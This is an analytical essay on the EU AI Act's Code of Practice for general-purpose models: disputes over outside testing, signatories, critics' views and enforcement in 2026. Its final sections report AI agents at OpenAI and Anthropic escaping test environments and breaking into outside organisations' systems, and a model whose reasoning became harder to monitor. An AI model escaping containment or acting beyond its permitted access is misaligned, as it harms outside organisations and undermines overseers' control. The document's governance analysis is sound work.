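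The final text lets each provider choose its own trigger points, which might depend on time, compute, or who has access to the model. The provider must describe and justify them in its Framework. This flexibility is sensible because a model can become more dangerous when it gets new tools, even without further training. In METR's example, testing takes place at each two-fold increase in effective compute and before the model gets new tools.

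The third draft also dropped the second draft's requirement to repeat evaluations every six months. METR's example includes a weaker version, which requires a full assessment of the developer's most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

### The dispute over outside testing

A company that tests its own model has an interest in finding it safe. Measure 17 of the first draft therefore called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The chairs left much open, including when outside testing was appropriate, who was qualified to do it, and how to allow for the industry's immaturity.

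The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for such external audits. Article 55 requires model evaluation but does not specify who must do it, and recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. Providers could reasonably read this as letting them choose between internal and external testing.

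The second draft summarised the arguments about outside assessment under Commitment 16. Providers said that there were still too few experienced evaluators, and that outside testing could be unnecessary and onerous and could in effect become a system of prior approval. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing before release. The chairs' compromise required outside assessment of a risk unless the provider had the expertise and information to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. Providers could disagree with the assessors' conclusions if they explained why in the Model Report.

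This answered the worry about prior approval well, because an outsider who can be overruled has no veto. It was less convincing on independence, because the provider decided whether its own evidence was sufficient.

The third draft required outside assessment before release unless a model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that some technology industry bodies called the requirement "burdensome". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, said more generally that parts of the draft were ahead of "ecosystem readiness" and would use up limited risk-management resources without clearly adding value.

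On the other side, the think tank interface defended mandatory third-party assessment in its *Position Statement* as essential for protecting European citizens, and argued that it could also strengthen European AI innovation. The think tank called it arguably the most contentious measure of the process.

The final text moved outside testing before release from the governance rules into Appendix 3.5, alongside the other rules on evaluations. Independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests, with two exceptions:

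- The model is similarly safe or safer with regard to that risk.
- The provider cannot find qualified evaluators, despite an early search (such as a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notifying any it has identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Supporters of outside testing got most of what they wanted, because such testing is now the default for a significantly more capable model and outside evaluators are entitled to the same kind of access, time and resources as internal teams. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but a provider whose search fails still faces consequences.

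The duty in Appendix 3.5 covers only model evaluations, whereas the third draft called for independent "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". Outsiders can therefore test how well the model hacks without reviewing whether the company's scenarios are plausible or its limit is too generous. In the invented example, they could check the 25 hours without examining the €100 million.

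### What companies were already doing

Much of the procedure was familiar to the largest companies. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Code's tiers and its rule on when providers may proceed closely follow this approach. The Code's second draft cited the commitments when it asked providers to disclose whether outsiders influence their decisions.

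*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Chin and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with public documents from over a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This weakens the complaint that the drafters had invented a new system of risk management. But five is a minority of the companies studied, and a passage in a policy does not prove that the company follows it.

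The Code goes furthest beyond the Seoul commitments in its detail and its requirements for outside scrutiny. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", whereas Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires them unless an exception applies. The Seoul commitments also did not include a minimum list of risks, detailed quality rules for tests or reports to a regulator with legal powers. Under them, a company could set its own thresholds without having to justify its safety margin to anyone.

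Harmful manipulation was a particularly awkward addition to the Code. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the final Code required signatories to assess manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. A hacking challenge has a clear solution, but it is much harder to measure whether a model could shift the beliefs of a large population, and researchers cannot ethically test this at full scale.

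Forecasting is also difficult. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. A taskforce of signatories discussed manipulation and the forecasting of risk tiers in March 2026, eight months after the Code's publication.

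METR's example also shows how much the Code leaves to a company's judgement. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the tiers or safeguards in the example, and warns that the safeguards may not be sufficient. In the November 2025 version, METR adds that it does not believe the example framework as a whole "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

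## How did companies, safety researchers and civil society judge the result?

Most leading developers signed the Code, although companies had pushed for lighter duties throughout the drafting. Researchers and civil society groups generally thought the Safety and Security chapter was worth having, but objected mainly that companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The Commission has been able to check those decisions since August 2026, and its first test case concerns two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic.

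### What companies asked for and what they got

| Demand | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Less compulsory outside testing, which providers called onerous | The second draft granted an exemption, which the third draft narrowed. The final text kept outside testing as the default. |
| Requirements that take account of "ecosystem readiness", as one submission on the third draft put it | The final text allows for cases where a provider cannot find qualified evaluators, and limits compulsory outside testing to model evaluations. |
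| Fewer mandatory risks (Hugging Face wanted to keep only cyber offence) | The final text kept all four. |
| Delay: in July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations | The duties for general-purpose models took effect on time. |

The last demand had more success elsewhere in the Act. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, while enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead.

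Lobbying may explain some of the changes to the Code, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The chairs dropped their numerical targets, which suited companies, but they also had good reasons of their own. The third draft was less favourable to providers on outside testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI's effects on society, welcomed changes that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude".

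The main evidence for company influence is the access that providers had. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a review by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, describes several closed workshops with providers late in the process. It concludes that the final text relies heavily on existing industry practice. Lobbying could explain this, but the chairs also needed methods that somebody already knew how to carry out. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing who proposed which changes between the third draft and the final text.

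### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, later listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It adds that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

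The length of the list is weak evidence of how many companies the chapter binds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signing the chapter is optional for providers with no plans to develop a model with systemic risk.

The companies gave different reasons for their decisions:

- **Anthropic** said in July 2025 that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported.
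- **Google** hoped the Code would give Europeans access to secure, high-quality AI tools. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, nevertheless warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe.
- **xAI** said the Act and the Code promoted safety in part, but called other parts harmful to innovation and objected especially to the copyright rules.
- **Meta** refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

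xAI therefore accepted the chapter that Working Group 2 had helped to write and rejected the work of Working Group 1. Meta's complaint has some basis where outside testing is concerned, because Article 55 does not explicitly require it. But Meta must still assess systemic risks if it has a top-tier model on the EU market.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Companies could refuse, as Meta did, but they were under pressure to sign. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

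### Is it the best framework of its kind?

The chairs and vice-chairs, judging their own work, called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" in the closing statement published by the Future of Life Institute. This claim is only comparative, so it could be true even if the chapter does not require very much. The chapter does clearly call for more outside testing and reporting than the Seoul commitments did.

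Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the chairs had "considerably diluted" the safeguards between the first and third drafts and had mostly drawn on what companies already did or had promised to do. She saw value in turning these practices into a shared standard, but thought the Code would, for now, help companies comply more than it would improve safety. The final text addressed part of her criticism by requiring providers to search for risks beyond the four mandatory ones.

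Marcus denied that the burden was excessive. She cited an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the systemic-risk rules would cover only about 25 models at the time. She also said that testing, monitoring and transparency would use a small fraction of the computing power needed to train such a model. Her argument is convincing for the largest developers, but it will become less so as smaller firms pass the compute threshold.

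ALLAI called the final text a "broadly positive step". Its main complaint about earlier drafts had been that they treated fundamental rights as secondary, and it was pleased that the final Code no longer did. This is a generous reading, since a provider can still exclude a rights risk that is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

In its strongest criticism, ALLAI argued that no systemic risk is acceptable and that commercial companies should not decide whether a risk is acceptable. It could see only commercial reasons for releasing a model with a demonstrated ability to help people make CBRN materials or carry out large cyber-attacks. If companies must justify their decisions anyway, ALLAI wanted them to show how the model would benefit the public.

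The absolute version of this argument goes too far. A model with a dangerous capability may add little risk if its safeguards work, and the Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, not to eliminate them. ALLAI has a stronger objection to who decides how much risk is acceptable, because the Code gives the AI Office no common limit to hold companies to.

ALLAI also complained, wrongly, that providers need not report on a specific model before releasing it. This contradicts ALLAI's own summary, which says signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market.

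AI safety organisations have mostly focused on getting the Code enforced. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders, with support from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the groups wanted the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, including fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

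This demand is more practical than ALLAI's because the Commission could start on it without rewriting the Code. But verification can only show the AI Office whether a company's results are true, not whether the company's limit was too high.

### Does the chapter suit AI agents?

The chairs finished their work just as companies were starting to sell AI agents, which can pursue a goal over many steps, use other software and act with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act does not suit agents well. The Act assumes that a model or system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. But an agent's risks can change whenever somebody connects it to a new tool.

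In the analysis, the Code compares favourably with the Act on one point, the deliberate misuse of agents. The Act says relatively little about it, whereas the Code requires extensive work on misuse and cybersecurity. Under the chapter's opening principles, providers should also consider the other software that people may connect to a model and the computing power available while it runs.

But the chapter applies only to models. If an airline builds a booking agent on a model bought from OpenAI, the chapter places no duties on the airline, and OpenAI may not know which of the airline's systems the agent can reach. OpenAI must consider such uses as far as they are reasonably foreseeable, which is difficult when thousands of businesses build their own agents.

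*Regulating AI Agents* also raises concerns about supervision. It argues that regulators learn little about what agents do from occasional checks, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need.

### Has the Code changed what companies do?

There is limited evidence that the Code had an effect. Google DeepMind's decision to add harmful manipulation to its framework is consistent with one but does not prove it. The AI Office accepted that signatories might need time to carry out all the measures, especially those on cybersecurity. Signatories must publish versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but ALLAI noted that these can be redacted or high-level summaries.

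The public documents do show how much companies still decide for themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives three examples:

- OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused during a test of its capabilities, OpenAI counted this as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This makes it less likely that OpenAI will miss a dangerous ability, but more likely that it will overestimate one.
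- OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's tendency to behave as intended.
- Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, it committed itself to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

None of these decisions necessarily breaks the Code. For example, the Code requires outside evaluators in most cases but lets a company choose which ones. Martino Lena argues that such decisions look technical but depend on values, such as which kind of error a company would rather make. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the stages at which these choices arise. Companies would have to record what they chose at each stage and why, so the Office could compare them.

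This would make comparison easier without requiring every company to use the same tests. It would not stop a company from making a bad choice, and a long list could easily become a form that companies fill in with standard phrases.

### Has the Commission followed the drafters' advice?

The chairs and vice-chairs warned in their closing statement that the Code would not be enough without a stronger AI Office. The Commission has followed some of their advice.

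They supported a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also wanted higher pay, faster recruitment and a team that would approach leading experts directly, as the UK had done. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The target of 100 and the count of 36 may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the shortfall is large. The Commission was recruiting more people at the time, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

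The drafters complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office, and they asked for a dedicated unit. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission's list of members includes Samwald and Bengio, who helped write the chapter and now advise on enforcing it.

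The panel has been useful. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself. The AI Office has begun to brief other advisory bodies on new capabilities and incidents. But the drafters had in mind a full-time unit, whereas the panel is advisory and its members have other jobs, mostly at universities.

The drafters wanted the Commission to publish a procedure for updating the chapter at the same time as the Code. They suggested a review about every two years, and emergency changes in very rare cases. On that schedule, the first review would be due around July 2027. In November 2026, 16 months after the Code was published, Martino Lena was still addressing her proposals to "the next Code revision". By then, developers were releasing models far more capable than the ones the drafters had named as examples.

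### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks by asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August, sets out how the Commission will evaluate models and run cases that may lead to fines. The regulation covers access to models, the choice of independent experts and the companies' right to respond, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

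In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported his warning that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

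*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (quoted in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

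The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk noted. These questions test Working Group 2's work quite directly. Loss of control and cyber offence are both on its mandatory list of risks, so neither company can argue that it had no reason to assess them.

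By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The main legal difficulty is that the incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin reported that some lawyers doubt the Act applies. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. It is unclear whether accidentally testing agents on real organisations, as the companies did, counts as testing in real-world conditions. A company would also find the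 exemption harder to claim if the model was already on the market when it was tested.

The Code is clearer on this point than the Act. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. ALLAI had warned in its review that models used only inside a company could cause harm through poor safety procedures or badly designed test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic may have fallen short of that promise even if the Act does not cover the tests. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act.
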